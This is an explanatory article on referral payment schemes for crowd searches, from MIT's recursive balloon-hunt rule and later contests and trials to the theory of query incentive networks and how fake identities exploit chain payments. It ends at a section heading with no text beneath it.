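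People may not do this sum, and the chance of $1,000 for a friend's lucky sighting may attract them more than its expected value suggests. *Can Reward Uncertainty Encourage Social Referrals?* describes a randomised experiment with more than 160,000 customers of a Chinese telecoms operator, in which referral schemes worked best when the sender's reward was uncertain. The reward under the MIT rule is also uncertain, though the setting is very different.

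Inviting a friend can also make the recruiter look bad, if it seems like making money out of the friendship. In experiments reported in *Why Prosocial Referral Incentives Work*, rewards for the person invited brought in more new customers than rewards for the sender, partly because senders expected to look good for passing on a benefit. MIT's offer rewarded both people if the recruit found a balloon, with the recruit getting twice as much as the recruiter.

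People who were recruited themselves may also feel less reluctant to recruit others. Gershon and Jiang (2024) found in *Referral Contagion* that customers who had joined through a referral made 31 to 57% more referrals than other customers with similar purchases. In their lab experiments, referred customers also thought it more socially appropriate to refer others. The model treats everyone alike, so it would not capture this difference between people who joined through a friend and people who came straight to the website.

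### When friends overlap

So far each person has had only one possible recruiter, but Ben may know both Ana and Dev. Pickard and colleagues extend their theorem to such networks, provided one person's silence never causes another to recruit fewer people. Overlapping friendships make keeping quiet less attractive. With ten people already searching, Ana's expected reward falls from $100 to $91 if Dev recruits Ben, because she faces another competitor and gets no share of his reward.

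Ana may also get no credit for telling Ben, because he might use Dev's link or sign up directly. If Ben tells nobody else, and ignoring the cost of the invitation, telling him still pays as long as the probability that he uses Ana's link is greater than 2/*M*. That threshold is one in five when ten people are searching and one in 500 when a thousand are, so in a large crowd telling Ben can pay even if he is unlikely to use her link.

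The extended theorem does not cover people who join only after hearing from several others. If Ben needs to hear from both Ana and Dev, Dev cannot recruit him if Ana stays silent. There is good evidence that people respond to repeated signals. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, analysed a country-scale experiment that randomly varied whether one or two of a person's friends received encouragement to share a coupon for mobile data. They found that signals from two friends reinforced each other rather than acting as independent invitations.

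It also matters whether the friends know each other. Ugander, Backstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Structural diversity in social contagion*, studied 54 million emails inviting people to join Facebook. Each email also listed other Facebook users who had the recipient's address. Recipients with two such contacts were much more likely to join if the two were not friends with each other. Among recipients whose contacts came from the same number of separate social groups, those with more contacts were generally less likely to join. This was not a randomised experiment, so people whose contacts came from several groups may have differed in other ways.

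The MIT rule can discourage recruiting when it takes two people to persuade Ben, because only one of them can be paid for recruiting him. Suppose ten people are searching, Ben will join only if both Ana and Dev invite him, and he is equally likely to use either link. If Dev invites him, Ana expects $114 if she does too and $100 if she doesn't, so she should still invite him. If Dev doesn't, her invitation achieves nothing, so even a small cost would deter her from sending it.

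## Do chain payments work in later trials?

Since 2009, researchers have tried referral payments in a contest for climate ideas, an international manhunt and several randomised trials. Most offered payment only to the direct recruiter, so there is better evidence on paying recruiters in general than on paying everyone in the winning chain, the unusual part of MIT's offer.

### A prize for finding people with ideas

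The closest copy of the MIT rule was used in a search for ideas. Climate CoLab, a website run by MIT, lets anyone submit proposals for dealing with climate change and typically gives $10,000 to one Grand Prize winner. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) describes a referral prize that the site added in 2014. The person who referred the winner would get $1,000, which was a tenth of the winner's reward instead of the half paid under the MIT rule. The person who referred that person would get $500, and payments would keep halving up the chain, as they did under the MIT rule, so referral payments would total less than $2,000 however long the chain was.

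The offer did not bring in many people. More than 36,000 people clicked on a referral link and over 1,000 of them asked for a link of their own, but only 351 joined the community, which had 78,390 members. Some of the 351 might have joined without the offer. Staff, who could not win the referral prize, posted links where they normally posted news about the site, and Duhaime and colleagues include people who came through those links in their count of recruits. No comparison group heard the same news without the offer.

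The recruits do seem to have come from further away. Of the 55 who answered a survey, 80% lived outside the United States, compared with 54% of all respondents. Long chains probably weren't the main reason, since only 42 of the 351 recruits joined through somebody who was also new to the site. The other 309 joined through an existing member or a staff link.

Recruits were far more active than other members. About 16% of them worked on a proposal, against 1.6% of the others, and 4.6% became finalists, against 0.3%. (The paper prints the last figure as .003%, but its counts give 0.3%.) Recruits were thus about 16 times as likely to become finalists, mostly because they were ten times as likely to submit anything. Among people who submitted, 28% of recruits and 19% of others became finalists. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

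The other members are also a poor comparison group. They include everyone who had ever signed up, for whatever reason, while the recruits had just seen a page about winning $10,000 for a proposal. People who reached that page through an ordinary advertisement might have submitted proposals as often as the recruits did.

The results of the 42 indirect recruits are the best sign that the chain mattered. Five of them worked on proposals, three became finalists, and one won the 2014 Grand Prize, so the site had to pay the recruiters. Of the 52 direct recruits who worked on proposals, 13 became finalists. Duhaime and colleagues suggest that members had already told the friends they thought had good ideas, and that the chain payments gave them a reason to tell people who might know somebody with a good idea. This is plausible, but five people are too few to show it. The site might have found the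 same winner by paying $1,000 to the direct recruiter and nothing further up the chain, because everyone who received a link would still have had a reason to pass it on.

### A manhunt in five cities

The Tag Challenge was harder than the balloon hunt because the targets moved. On 31 March 2012, five volunteers posing as jewel-thief suspects walked around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington in T-shirts with the contest's logo. The organisers, who had funding from the US State Department, released a mugshot of each suspect at 8 a.m. local time and gave teams 12 hours to photograph them. The winning team, CrowdScanner, found the suspects in Bratislava, New York and Washington, although none of its members was in any of the five cities.

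*Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization* (Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues) describes the team's payment rule. If the team won, anyone who photographed a suspect would get $500, and the person who had invited the photographer would get $100. Recruiters would also get $1 for each of the first 2,000 people who signed up through their links. Payments for finding all five suspects would have totaled $3,000 and payments for sign-ups $2,000, which together equal the $5,000 prize.

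Members of the team later called this rule "recursive", but it paid only one level. If Ana invited Ben, Ben invited Cara and Cara photographed a suspect, Ben would get $100 and Ana would get only $1 for signing Ben up. The $100 is enough to make an invitation worthwhile once more than five people are looking for the same suspect, by the condition given earlier for the lost dog.

Referrals seem to have accounted for little of the recruiting. Most visitors to the team's website came from a post on Slashdot, a technology news site, and from the team's comments on forums. Fewer than 50 people "liked" its Facebook page. Two of the three finders were already interested in crowdsourcing, including David Alan Grier, the president-elect of the IEEE Computer Society, who had a podcast on the subject. Rahwan and colleagues concede that social networks "did not play an explicit role" in the victory,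 and they describe no chain of invitations behind any of the three finds.

The rival teams provide a rough comparison. For each suspect, Tag Team offered $400 to the finder, $100 to the referrer and $500 to charity. TeamRave promised the finder the whole $1,000. No rival found more than one suspect. Tag Team's payments were so close to the winner's that the payment rule can't explain the difference in their results.

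Rahwan and colleagues attribute their success largely to credibility. Someone with a photograph has to choose which team to send it to, and will prefer one that looks honest and likely to win. The winners thought Tag Team looked like a spammer because it had sent unsolicited tweets to so many people and organisations. This is their account of their competitors, but it resembles DARPA's explanation for the balloon contest.

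### Did people aim their messages?

In the balloon hunt, nobody knew where to look, so a friend anywhere might be useful. In the Tag Challenge, people knew the five cities, so they could choose whom to tell. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, used 1,263 tweets about the contest to see whether people were selective in this way. They left out the teams' own tweets and separated those that mentioned a particular user from those that went only to the sender's followers.

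As the contest approached, the share of tweets that mentioned somebody rose to about 70%, and about 65% of the people mentioned were in one of the five target cities. Together, these figures imply that 46% of tweets mentioned someone in a target city. To estimate what would happen if nobody directed messages toward those cities, Rutherford and colleagues simulated messages moving at random between 280 metropolitan areas, with more traffic between places that had more flights. Only 5% of the messages ended up in the target cities. The simulation came close to the real figure when 30% of the moves were deliberately made to the connected place nearest a target city. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that about one message in three was targeted.

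That estimate depends heavily on where the senders were. The simulation assumes that 39% of untargeted messages stay within the sender's metropolitan area. If many of the people tweeting about the contest lived in London or New York, ordinary conversation with their neighbours would send far more than 5% of messages to the target cities. A mention on Twitter can also be a reply or a joke. People may well have aimed their messages, but the one-in-three figure is weakly supported.

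The tweets also concerned all the teams together, whatever each team paid, so they can't show whether money made people choose recipients more carefully. Rutherford and colleagues suggest paying more for recruits closer to the target, but did not try it. They also claim that within 12 hours a mobilised network can in principle find anyone who is not particularly hiding, but nobody found two of the five suspects, though neither was hiding.

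### How often would a search like MIT's succeed?

A contest that somebody wins attracts more attention than a search that fails, so the balloon hunt might make this kind of search look more reliable than it is. In *The limits of social mobilization*, Rutherford and colleagues simulated 500 searches for balloons in DARPA's ten locations. Each search began with a group of recruits at MIT and followed these rules:

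- Each active recruit brings in 0.89 others on average, a figure fitted to MIT's data. Most bring in nobody and a few bring in many.
- Recruits wait before inviting anyone, for a day and a half on average but sometimes for much longer, as in the newsletter campaign.
- Each active recruit also tells 400 "passive" recruits, who look for balloons but don't sign up or invite anyone.
- About two thirds of a recruit's friends tend to live nearby, and the rest can live anywhere in the country.
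- Everyone reports any balloon within two kilometres.

The simulated searches found all ten balloons 89% of the time, but they had no deadline, and some could run for years. The median successful search took 2.3 days, so only about 45% of all searches finished within that time. Slightly fewer would have finished within two days, the time MIT took after opening its website.

Nearly all the searchers are passive recruits. MIT's team directly recruited 164 people. If each active recruit brings in an average of 0.89 more, a search that starts with 164 people and runs its course reaches about 1,500 active recruits. With 400 passive recruits for each of them, about 600,000 people are looking for balloons. Rutherford and colleagues chose 400 because the most active Facebook users had roughly that many friends, about twice the average. They found that a reasonable level of success required at least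 200 passive recruits for each active one and a search radius of at least two kilometres.

They conclude that MIT's result was plausible without mass media, though at the limit of what such a search can do. But they acknowledge that press coverage would have the same effect as passive recruitment, since both create people who know about the search without having signed up. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether the 600,000 heard from a friend or from CNN. It also holds the payments fixed, so the 89% is the success rate for a search that recruits as well as MIT's did, and doesn't show how a search without chain payments would have done.

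Later contests suggest that it is hard to succeed without publicity. In *Impossible by Conventional Means*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) review ten challenges held between 2009 and 2018. They conclude from three of them (My HeartMap, CLIQR Quest and Black Rock Atlas) that social media needs mass media.

The review also includes a new simulation based on FiftyNifty, a 2017 campaign to get voters in all 50 states to contact their representatives. The simulation starts with 1,000 Democrats in the Massachusetts county that contains Cambridge and follows Facebook friendships between counties. As Rutherford and colleagues made the simulated people less willing to join through someone from the other party, the campaign succeeded less often. Wyoming was the hardest state to reach.

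Campaigns also did better when they began in a state whose friendships were spread evenly over the rest of the country. Recruitment chains in the model are short, so the first few recruits largely determine which places the campaign can reach. An organiser may therefore gain as much from choosing the first recruits well as from rewarding long chains.

*Measuring and Predicting Speed of Social Mobilization* (2013) describes another contest that copied MIT's approach, a hunt for five knights organised for Langley Castle Hotel in England. It gave people a financial reason to build large teams. The researchers studied what makes recruitment fast and did not compare payment rules, so the contest doesn't help in judging MIT's approach.

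### Trials that pay only the direct recruiter

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a payment from everything else that makes a campaign succeed, but most pay only one level of recruiter.

*Enhancing Recruitment of Adolescents Aged 16-18 Years in a Web-Based Peer Network* (Eddy, Sacks-Davis and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 463 Australian teenagers to one of two offers for completing a survey and inviting their friends to do the same. In one group, everybody got 5 Australian dollars (about US$3.30) for completing the survey and nothing for referrals. In the other, the teenager and the friends each got another 5 dollars for every friend who took part, up to a total of 30 dollars each.

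With the referral payment, 18.5% of the teenagers recruited at least one friend, compared with 5.6% without it. These percentages leave out 144 people who did not finish the survey, and more people in the group without the referral payment dropped out after learning what they would get. Eddy and colleagues warn that this uneven dropout could exaggerate the effect. But if we count every dropout as having recruited nobody, the figures are 13% and 4%, so the dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

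The trial has two other limitations. The friends also earned more in the paid group, so some of the effect may come from paying the recruit rather than the recruiter. Even with the payment, each teenager recruited only 0.25 friends on average, far too few to sustain a chain. In any case, the researchers did not let the friends invite anyone.

The size of the payment sometimes matters. Eddy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schonlau and others offered members of an internet survey panel $15 or $30 for each recruit, and offered some recruits a $20 bonus for signing up. The higher payment and the bonus worked better together than either did alone.

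*Monetary incentives and peer referral in promoting secondary distribution of HIV self-testing* describes the 2022 Chinese trial by Zhou and others mentioned earlier, in which men gave test kits to people they knew. In the paid groups, the distributor and the contact each received 20 yuan (about $3) when the contact uploaded a verified result, for up to five contacts. Adding money raised the number of contacts who tested. The Australian trial also paid both sides.

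Payment does not always help. *Investigating the effect of providing monetary incentives to participants on completion rates* reports a trial within a larger study that paid some participants if someone they had nominated provided data. The payment had no detectable effect on whether participants nominated anyone or whether that person completed the questionnaires. The researchers suggest that participants had too little control over what the other person did. Someone at the top of a long chain has even less control, since their payment depends on people they may never have met.

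Two experiments on online platforms tested reward designs. In the Chinese telecoms experiment from *Can Reward Uncertainty Encourage Social Referrals?*, described earlier, uncertain rewards for senders worked best when recipients got certain rewards, which the MIT rule does not give them. In the other experiment, Castillo, Petrie and Wardell offered to donate to a charity if a donor posted about it on Facebook. About 37% of donors posted for a $1 donation and 39% for $5, and each extra dollar their friends gave cost more than a dollar in incentives.

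Some researchers prevent long referral chains. *Randomized Controlled Trial Testing an HIV/STI Prevention Intervention Among People Leaving Incarceration* paid participants for referrals but limited how many each could make, so that one social network would not dominate the sample. Participants could not earn referral payments if the person who referred them had also been referred. A medical trial would have trouble generalising from a very large recruitment tree, even though such a tree is a success in a balloon hunt.

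Chains can also continue when only direct recruiters earn money. Gershon and Jiang estimate that the extra referrals that referred customers make account for 20 to 36% of the difference in value between them and other customers. An organiser who pays one level may therefore get some of the benefit of a chain without paying for more levels, so a fair test of the MIT rule has to compare it with a one-level payment rather than no payment.

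### A trial that pays the whole chain

*Referral Incentives in Crowdfunding* (Naroditskiy, Stein and colleagues, 2014) compared chain rewards with rewards for direct recruits only and with no referral reward. The researchers set up a website in support of a cancer charity, emailed students at the University of Southampton and asked everyone who signed up to invite others. Each sign-up added one point to a shared total, and the researchers promised to donate £500 each time the total passed certain thresholds. They randomly assigned 412 people to four groups. The first earned no extra points for recruits, the second earned one point for each direct recruit and the third earned three. The fourth earned one point for each direct recruit, half a point for each person that recruit brought in, a quarter at the next level, and so on.

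| Extra points for recruits | People | Clicked to share | Brought a visitor | Brought a sign-up | Total sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5 |
| One | 104 | 13% | 9% | 5% | 6 |
| Three | 103 | 21% | 18% | 11% | 24 |
| One, then halving along the chain | 103 | 18% | 12% | 1% | 2 |

The second and fourth groups earned the same for a direct recruit, so any difference between them should come from the higher levels. People in the chain group were slightly more likely to bring a visitor to the site and less likely to bring in someone who signed up, but neither difference is statistically significant. Offering three points for a direct recruit clearly worked better than offering no extra points on all these measures, and better than the chain payment on sign-ups.

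This is the only one of these trials designed to isolate the extra effect of the higher levels, but it is too small to do so. The figures are compatible with the chain payments causing anything from a 5-point drop to an 11-point rise in bringing in a visitor. None of the people who joined through a referral recruited anyone else, so nobody earned a half point, and the trial could measure only whether the *promise* of higher-level rewards changed behaviour.

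The promise was also weak, because the points went to a charity appeal and not to the recruiter, and the total was just over 2,000 when the experiment ended, far below the next threshold of 10,000. Naroditskiy and colleagues were surprised that people responded to the three-point offer. Unlike in the balloon hunt, recruits did not compete with their recruiters, since every sign-up helped the same cause.

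A trial would need to be much larger to produce many second-level recruits. Participants in the Southampton trial brought in 0.09 people each, so if their recruits did equally well, it would take about 12,000 participants to produce 100 recruits at the second level. Naroditskiy and colleagues cite a similar finding by Goel, Watts and Goldstein, who studied seven online settings and found that people who arrive through a referral very rarely bring in anyone else.

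## How large a reward does a chain of recruiters need?

Under the MIT rule, the organiser sets every payment in the chain. Suppose instead that each recruiter decides how much to pass on. The family offers Ana $100 for news of its dog. Ana hasn't seen the dog, so she offers Ben part of the $100 and plans to keep the rest. A small offer leaves her with more money if Ben gets the news. But Ben then has less to offer his friends, and the question may never reach anybody who has seen the dog.

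This arrangement is a fixed-payment contract, in which each recruiter offers the next person a set sum and keeps the difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan introduced a model of such chains in 2005 and called it a query incentive network. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks* (Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, 2007) sets out the model and extends its results. The main finding is that the required reward depends on how rare the answer is and how many contacts people have. If the network is too sparse, the organiser may need "an enormous investment" (Kleinberg, 2006, *Social Networks, Incentives, and Search*).

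### The model

The organiser asks its contacts, who form the first level of a tree, and they can ask their own contacts, who form the second level, and so on. Each person has the answer with probability 1/*n*, independently of everyone else, so a larger *n* means a rarer answer. The branching factor *b* is the average number of new people each person can ask. MIT's figure of 0.80 is not comparable with *b* because it counted the people each participant actually recruited.

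Asking is free, but everyone who passes an answer back bears a cost of one unit, say $1. Without this cost, people would pass the answer back for any positive sum, so the organiser could get it for almost nothing. Someone offered exactly $1 breaks even and, by assumption, still passes the answer back.

Kleinberg and Raghavan made the tree random because a Nash equilibrium in a fixed tree would require everyone to know the whole network, but real people know little beyond their own friends. In the random tree, each person has *d* possible contacts, each present with probability *q*, so *b* is *q* × *d*. People choose their offers before they learn who is present.

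The tipping point for *b* is again 1. If *b* is below 1, no reward is enough to reliably find a very rare answer. The tree has some chance of growing forever when *b* is above 1. If it does, the number of people multiplies by about *b* at each level, so reaching *n* people takes about log *n* / log *b* levels. An organiser who could order people to take part would only have to cover their costs, about $1 for each person in the winning chain. Self-interested recruiters also want a margin, which can become very large.

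### How much Ana passes on

Suppose Ana receives an offer of *r* and offers *s* to each of her contacts. If the organiser accepts an answer that came through her, she receives *r*, pays *s* and bears the cost of $1. Her expected payoff is

(*r* − 1 − *s*) × (the chance that *s* buys an answer)

If several answers come back, the organiser chooses between them by a rule that Ana's offer doesn't affect.

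Raising *s* helps Ana only if it carries the question at least one level further. Let *u*ⱼ be the smallest offer that carries the question *j* levels. *u*₁ is $1, which is enough for Ben to answer if he can, but not to ask anyone else. *u*₂ is $2, because Ben must offer Cara $1 and also cover his own cost. Let *P*ⱼ be the chance that somebody in the *j* levels below Ana has the answer. Ana prefers searching *j* levels to searching *j* − 1 if

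(*r* − 1 − *u*ⱼ) *P*ⱼ ≥ (*r* − 1 − *u*ⱼ₋₁) *P*ⱼ₋₁

The smallest *r* for which this holds is *u*ⱼ₊₁, because Ana is herself one of the levels that the organiser's offer has to reach. Write Δⱼ for *u*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ₋₁, the extra reward needed to reach level *j*. Setting the two sides equal and rearranging gives

Δⱼ₊₁ = 1 + Δⱼ / (*P*ⱼ/*P*ⱼ₋₁ − 1)

The 1 covers Ana's cost and the rest is her margin. (The original model allows only whole-number rewards, so it rounds each increment up.)

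### Why the threshold is two contacts

While answers are rare, the chance of finding one is roughly proportional to the number of people asked. After the first few levels, each further level therefore multiplies the chance by about *b*, and the equation becomes

Δⱼ₊₁ ≈ 1 + Δⱼ / (*b* − 1)

To see where the *b* − 1 comes from, suppose Ana must offer Ben another $10 to reach one more level. If *b* is 2, the extra level doubles her chance of being paid, so she will accept half her previous margin. She therefore needs $10 left after raising her offer, down from $20. If *b* is 1.5, the extra level multiplies her chance by only 1.5, so she needs $20 left, down from $30. If *b* is 3, she needs only $5 left, down from $15.

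Whoever recruited Ana has to provide this margin on top of their own, and the same calculation applies to them. When *b* is 1.5, each increment is therefore $1 more than double the one before: $1, $3, $7, $15, $31 and so on. When *b* is 3, each increment is $1 plus half the one before, so the increments don't grow without limit, however deep the search goes. An increment of $10, for example, would be followed by $6, $4, $3 and $2.50, shrinking towards $2.

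The number of levels needed grows in proportion to log *n*. Above the threshold, each level adds a roughly constant amount, so the total reward also grows in proportion to log *n*. Below it, each level adds about 1/(*b* − 1) times as much as the one before, so the total grows as a power of *n*. For *b* = 1.5 the power is about 1.7, so if the answer becomes ten times rarer, the reward has to be about 50 times larger. For *b* = 3, the same change adds about two levels to the chain and about $4 to the reward.

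This argument is only a heuristic, but Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the threshold is real. A reward of order log *n* is enough to find an answer with constant probability when *b* is above 2, whereas the organiser needs a power of *n* when *b* is between 1 and 2. "Constant" here means a fixed chance of success, such as one half, that stays the same as the answer gets rarer and is below the chance that the tree survives. The result is surprising because nothing special happens to the tree itself at *b* = 2, only to the recruiters' margins. On both sides of the threshold, a tree that survives very probably contains an answer within a number of levels of order log *n*.

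The table applies the full equation, without rounding, to an answer that one person in 1,000 has. In the thin tree, half the people have one contact and half have two, so *b* is 1.5. In the bushy tree, everybody has three.

| Tree | Levels reached | Chance of an answer | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (*b* = 1.5) | 5 | 2% | $12 |
| Thin | 10 | 15% | $280 |
| Thin | 15 | 66% | $25,700 |
| Bushy (*b* = 3) | 2 | 1% | $2 |
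| Bushy | 4 | 11% | $5 |
| Bushy | 6 | 66% | $9 |

For the same 66% chance, the thin tree needs two and a half times as many levels as the bushy one but almost 3,000 times as much money. Most of that money stays near the top. If Ana is on the first level of the thin tree, she keeps about $17,400 of the $25,700 and offers the rest to her contacts. The MIT rule instead pays the finder most and the first recruiter least.

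### Other trees, single lines and near-certain success

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that each possible contact in the random tree is present or absent independently of the others. Arcaute and colleagues show that the threshold stays at 2 without this assumption, whatever the distribution of the number of contacts, as long as that number has a maximum and people's numbers of contacts are independent of one another.

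The worst case is a single line, in which each person has exactly one new contact. Ten people are only slightly more likely than nine to include somebody with the answer, so a recruiter wants a very large margin before paying for the tenth. The equation multiplies the increment by about 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, so the reward grows like a factorial. Reaching ten people in a line takes more than $125,000. If one person in 1,000 has the answer, there is a 1% chance that any of those ten has it. An even chance would require about 700 people.

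Arcaute and colleagues also found that the threshold disappears if the organiser requires the chance of failure to be at most 1/*n*. The reward then has to be at least some power of *n*, even when *b* is far above 2. Once a search is very likely to succeed, another level can add little to the chance of success, so recruiters will pay for it only if their margins are huge.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on the tree. In the bushy tree above, $19 is enough to reach eight levels, which gives a 99.995% chance of success. A ninth level would raise the reward to about $200 and a tenth to about $3.5 million, but the organiser doesn't need them. In the thin tree, a 99.9% chance takes 25 levels and a reward of about $2 × 10²⁰, which is far more money than exists.

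The thin tree also shows a gap in one of the proofs. Arcaute and colleagues state that a reward equal to some power of *n* is always enough for near-certain success if everybody has at least one contact and *b* is above 1. Their proof assumes that the chance of failure falls extremely fast once the search is deep enough, which is true when everybody has at least two contacts. If some people have only one contact, the chance of failure falls by a roughly constant factor per level. The search then needs many more levels, and by the equation above the reward grows faster than any power of *n*.

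### Sharing the reward instead of fixing a sum

The balloon hunt prompted Cebrián, Coviello and colleagues (2012) to study a different contract in *Finding red balloons with split contracts*. They kept the random tree and the cost of passing an answer back, but let recruiters ask for a share instead of offering a sum. Coviello's thesis, *Towards theories of social interaction over networks* (2015), includes a version of the analysis.

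In a split contract, the finder first receives the whole reward, and each recruiter then receives a share of what the person they recruited received. Suppose the family offers $2,000 for news of the dog and everyone asks for half. If Cara has the answer, she receives $2,000, keeps $1,000 and passes $1,000 to Ben. Ben keeps $500 and passes $500 to Ana, who keeps $250 and returns $250 to the family. The payments are the same under the MIT rule, except that the last $250 goes to charity instead of the family.

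In the game that Coviello analyses, each person learns what share their recruiter wants, then either chooses what share to ask of their own contacts, which doesn't have to be half, or asks nobody. If several people have the answer, the one closest to the organiser in the tree gets paid.

A small example shows how this game differs from the one with fixed payments. Suppose the reward is $100. Ben will pass on his own answer if he keeps $1 to cover his cost, so Ana can ask him for 99% of what he receives. If she also wants him to ask Cara, she has to leave him slightly more. Ben will ask Cara for 99%, so if Cara has the answer he receives $99, and he must keep $1 of that. Ana can therefore ask for only 98/99 of what he receives, or about 98.99%.

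If Ben has the answer himself, this more generous split costs Ana about one cent. Under a fixed-payment contract, she would have lost a dollar, because she would have had to offer Ben $2 instead of $1 to get him to ask Cara. With fixed payments, a recruiter pays for a deep search even when the answer is close by, whereas with shares she pays most of the cost of a longer chain only when the answer is further away.

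Ana therefore needs much less persuasion to extend the search. The ratio that makes the increments grow so fast in a thin tree still applies, but it now multiplies about a cent instead of a dollar. Coviello proves that, for any *b* above 1, a reward proportional to the number of levels, and so of order log *n*, is enough to find the answer with constant probability. No contract can achieve a lower order, because the organiser must at least cover the costs of everyone in the chain. In a single line, a reward of order *n*² is enough, whereas under fixed payments the required reward grows factorially.

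The proof assumes that the organiser pays the closest person with the answer, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed other ways of choosing whom to pay. According to Coviello, this difference does not explain the advantage of split contracts, because the same selection rule would make fixed payments even more expensive.

For the thin tree in the table, his theorem guarantees that a reward of about $1,000 is enough for a 66% chance of success, compared with $25,700 under fixed payments. For the bushy tree, the guaranteed amount is about $210, compared with $9 under fixed payments. A much smaller reward would probably be enough, so the guarantee doesn't show which contract is better when people have many contacts. The organiser also gets most of the money back. When the reward is large enough to meet the theorem's condition, nobody in the chain keeps more than about $1.33, so the final cost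 is close to $1 for each person in it.

Near-certain success still requires a large reward. The introduction to Coviello's analysis says a reward of order *n* log *n* is enough to reduce the chance of failure to 1/*n* in a tree that cannot die out, but his theorem, as stated, gives *n*² log *n*. Both are upper limits on the reward needed, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, report that split contracts need a reward that grows as a power of *n* in this case. They propose a different rule, which gives most of the reward to the finder and the finder's direct recruiter.

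### When people expect the search to fail

These results concern one Nash equilibrium, and there are others. Kleinberg and Raghavan claimed that the equilibrium of their game was essentially unique, but Coviello gives a counterexample. Suppose nobody from the third level down ever offers their contacts more than $1, whatever they receive. People on the second level then have no reason to offer more than $2, and people on the first level no reason to offer more than some fixed sum. The question therefore stops after a few levels, even if the organiser offers a million dollars.

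This is an equilibrium because nobody on the third level receives an offer large enough to make their stubbornness costly. Coviello rules it out by requiring people to choose the best response to every offer they might receive, including offers that nobody makes in equilibrium. This requirement removes the bad equilibria from both games. It is reasonable for people who think carefully about each offer, but a recruiter who merely expects others to be stingy could still stop a search early, and split contracts do not prevent this.

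### How close is this to the MIT rule?

Coviello presents split contracts as a model of MIT's strategy, but the MIT rule fixed every share at one half. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) distinguishes decentralised rules, in which participants choose what to offer, from centralised ones, in which the organiser decides how to distribute the reward. The split-contract game is decentralised, while MIT's offer was centralised.

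The difference is large because the equilibrium shares are far from one half. In the $100 example, Ana asks Ben for almost 99% of what he receives. A real finder might refuse to give up that much, or might report directly to the organiser. MIT let the finder of each balloon keep $2,000, which made the offer easy to explain and attractive to pass on.

Fixed halves would also require a large reward in this model. The first person in a chain of 15 would receive 1/2¹⁵ of the reward, so the reward would have to be at least $32,768 for that person to cover a cost of $1. Each extra level would double the minimum. Since the number of levels grows with log *n*, the reward would have to grow as a power of *n* for every branching factor, including those above 2. The log *n* result therefore depends on letting people adjust their shares and does not show that the MIT rule is efficient.

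MIT largely avoided this problem because its finders reported directly to the team. Recruiters did not have to pass the answer back, so one who was due only a few cents could not delay it.

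## How do fake identities exploit the payments, and what stops them?

The MIT rule pays everyone in the winning chain, so a person who can occupy two places in the chain collects twice. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* gives the example of a chain of Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, in which Dave spots a balloon and should get $2,000. If Dave uses his own link to sign up an invented person, then reports the balloon in that person's name, the fake gets $2,000 as the finder and Dave gets $1,000 for recruiting the fake. The table shows what happens if he adds more fakes.

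| Fakes Dave adds | Dave | Carol | Bob | Alice | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| 1 | $3,000 | $500 | $250 | $125 | $125 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $250 | $125 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| 3 | $3,750 | $125 | $62.50 | $31.25 | $31.25 |

With *m* fake identities, Dave collects $4,000 × (1 − 1/2ᵐ⁺¹). Pickard and colleagues point out that this approaches $4,000 as *m* grows. Because the total is capped, Dave's gain is money that would otherwise have gone to the people who recruited him and to the charity.

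Carol can also cheat by signing up a fake identity and sending Dave the fake's link instead of her own. The fake then gets $1,000 and Carol gets $500, so she collects $1,500 instead of $1,000. Dave still gets his $2,000 and has no reason to object, but Bob and Alice each lose half of their payments. With more fakes, Carol's total approaches $2,000.

Dave's version is more tempting because he can wait until he has seen a balloon, while Carol has to set up her fake before she knows whether anyone she invites will succeed. At MIT's final size of about 4,400 people, Carol would have raised her expected reward by only about $1.14 by putting a fake between herself and one friend who recruits nobody, even if the team had been certain to win.

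If everyone in the chain adds one fake, Dave gets $3,000, but Carol gets $750, Bob $187.50 and Alice $47. The recruiters all get less than if everybody had been honest, which weakens the reason to recruit. By the condition given earlier for the lost dog, if Carol invites a friend who tells nobody else, the MIT rule raises her expected reward once more than two people are searching for the same balloon. If she expects any finder to add three fakes, inviting the friend raises her expected reward only once more than 30 people are searching.

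### Has anyone tried it?

Pickard and colleagues found no successful attack of this kind in the MIT team's data. They suggest this was because the contest may have been too short for people to notice the opportunity, and because participants had to give a social security number to collect their money.

The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that the rule was safe. Fakes earn money only in a winning chain, and Rutherford and colleagues reported that five of the ten finders didn't belong to any recruitment tree, so a fake could have earned money in only five chains. The requirement to give a social security number would explain well why any fakes failed at the payment stage, but it could deter only people who knew about it in advance. It also fits badly with an offer meant to attract people abroad, most of whom have no such number.

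Paid surveys provide better evidence, because they run for longer and pay for every recruit. Many use respondent-driven sampling, in which participants receive a few coupons to invite people they know. *A Web-Based, Respondent-Driven Sampling Survey Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* describes an attack on one such survey, called Kai Noi. The researchers found 318 fraudulent enrolments, 317 of them recruits. Staff became suspicious when someone who seemed to be the same person kept phoning about payments for different participants. They called the phone numbers on file and reached people who had never taken the survey. These people had rented out their numbers online, forwarding the survey's text messages for $0.60 to $1.60. The attacker also seems to have cleared cookies after each interview or used private browsing to get past another check.

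The researchers cancelled the coupons linked to these enrolments and began paying recruits three days after the survey instead of three minutes. They saw no further signs of fraud. The delay may have made the scheme less attractive, though the attacker might also have stopped because the coupons no longer worked, or found a way to avoid detection.

*Smartphone-based Respondent Driven Sampling (RDS)* describes a simpler, small-scale version of Carol's attack, in which participants use the invitation codes meant for their friends to pose as their own recruits.

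### Paying mainly the finder and the finder's recruiter

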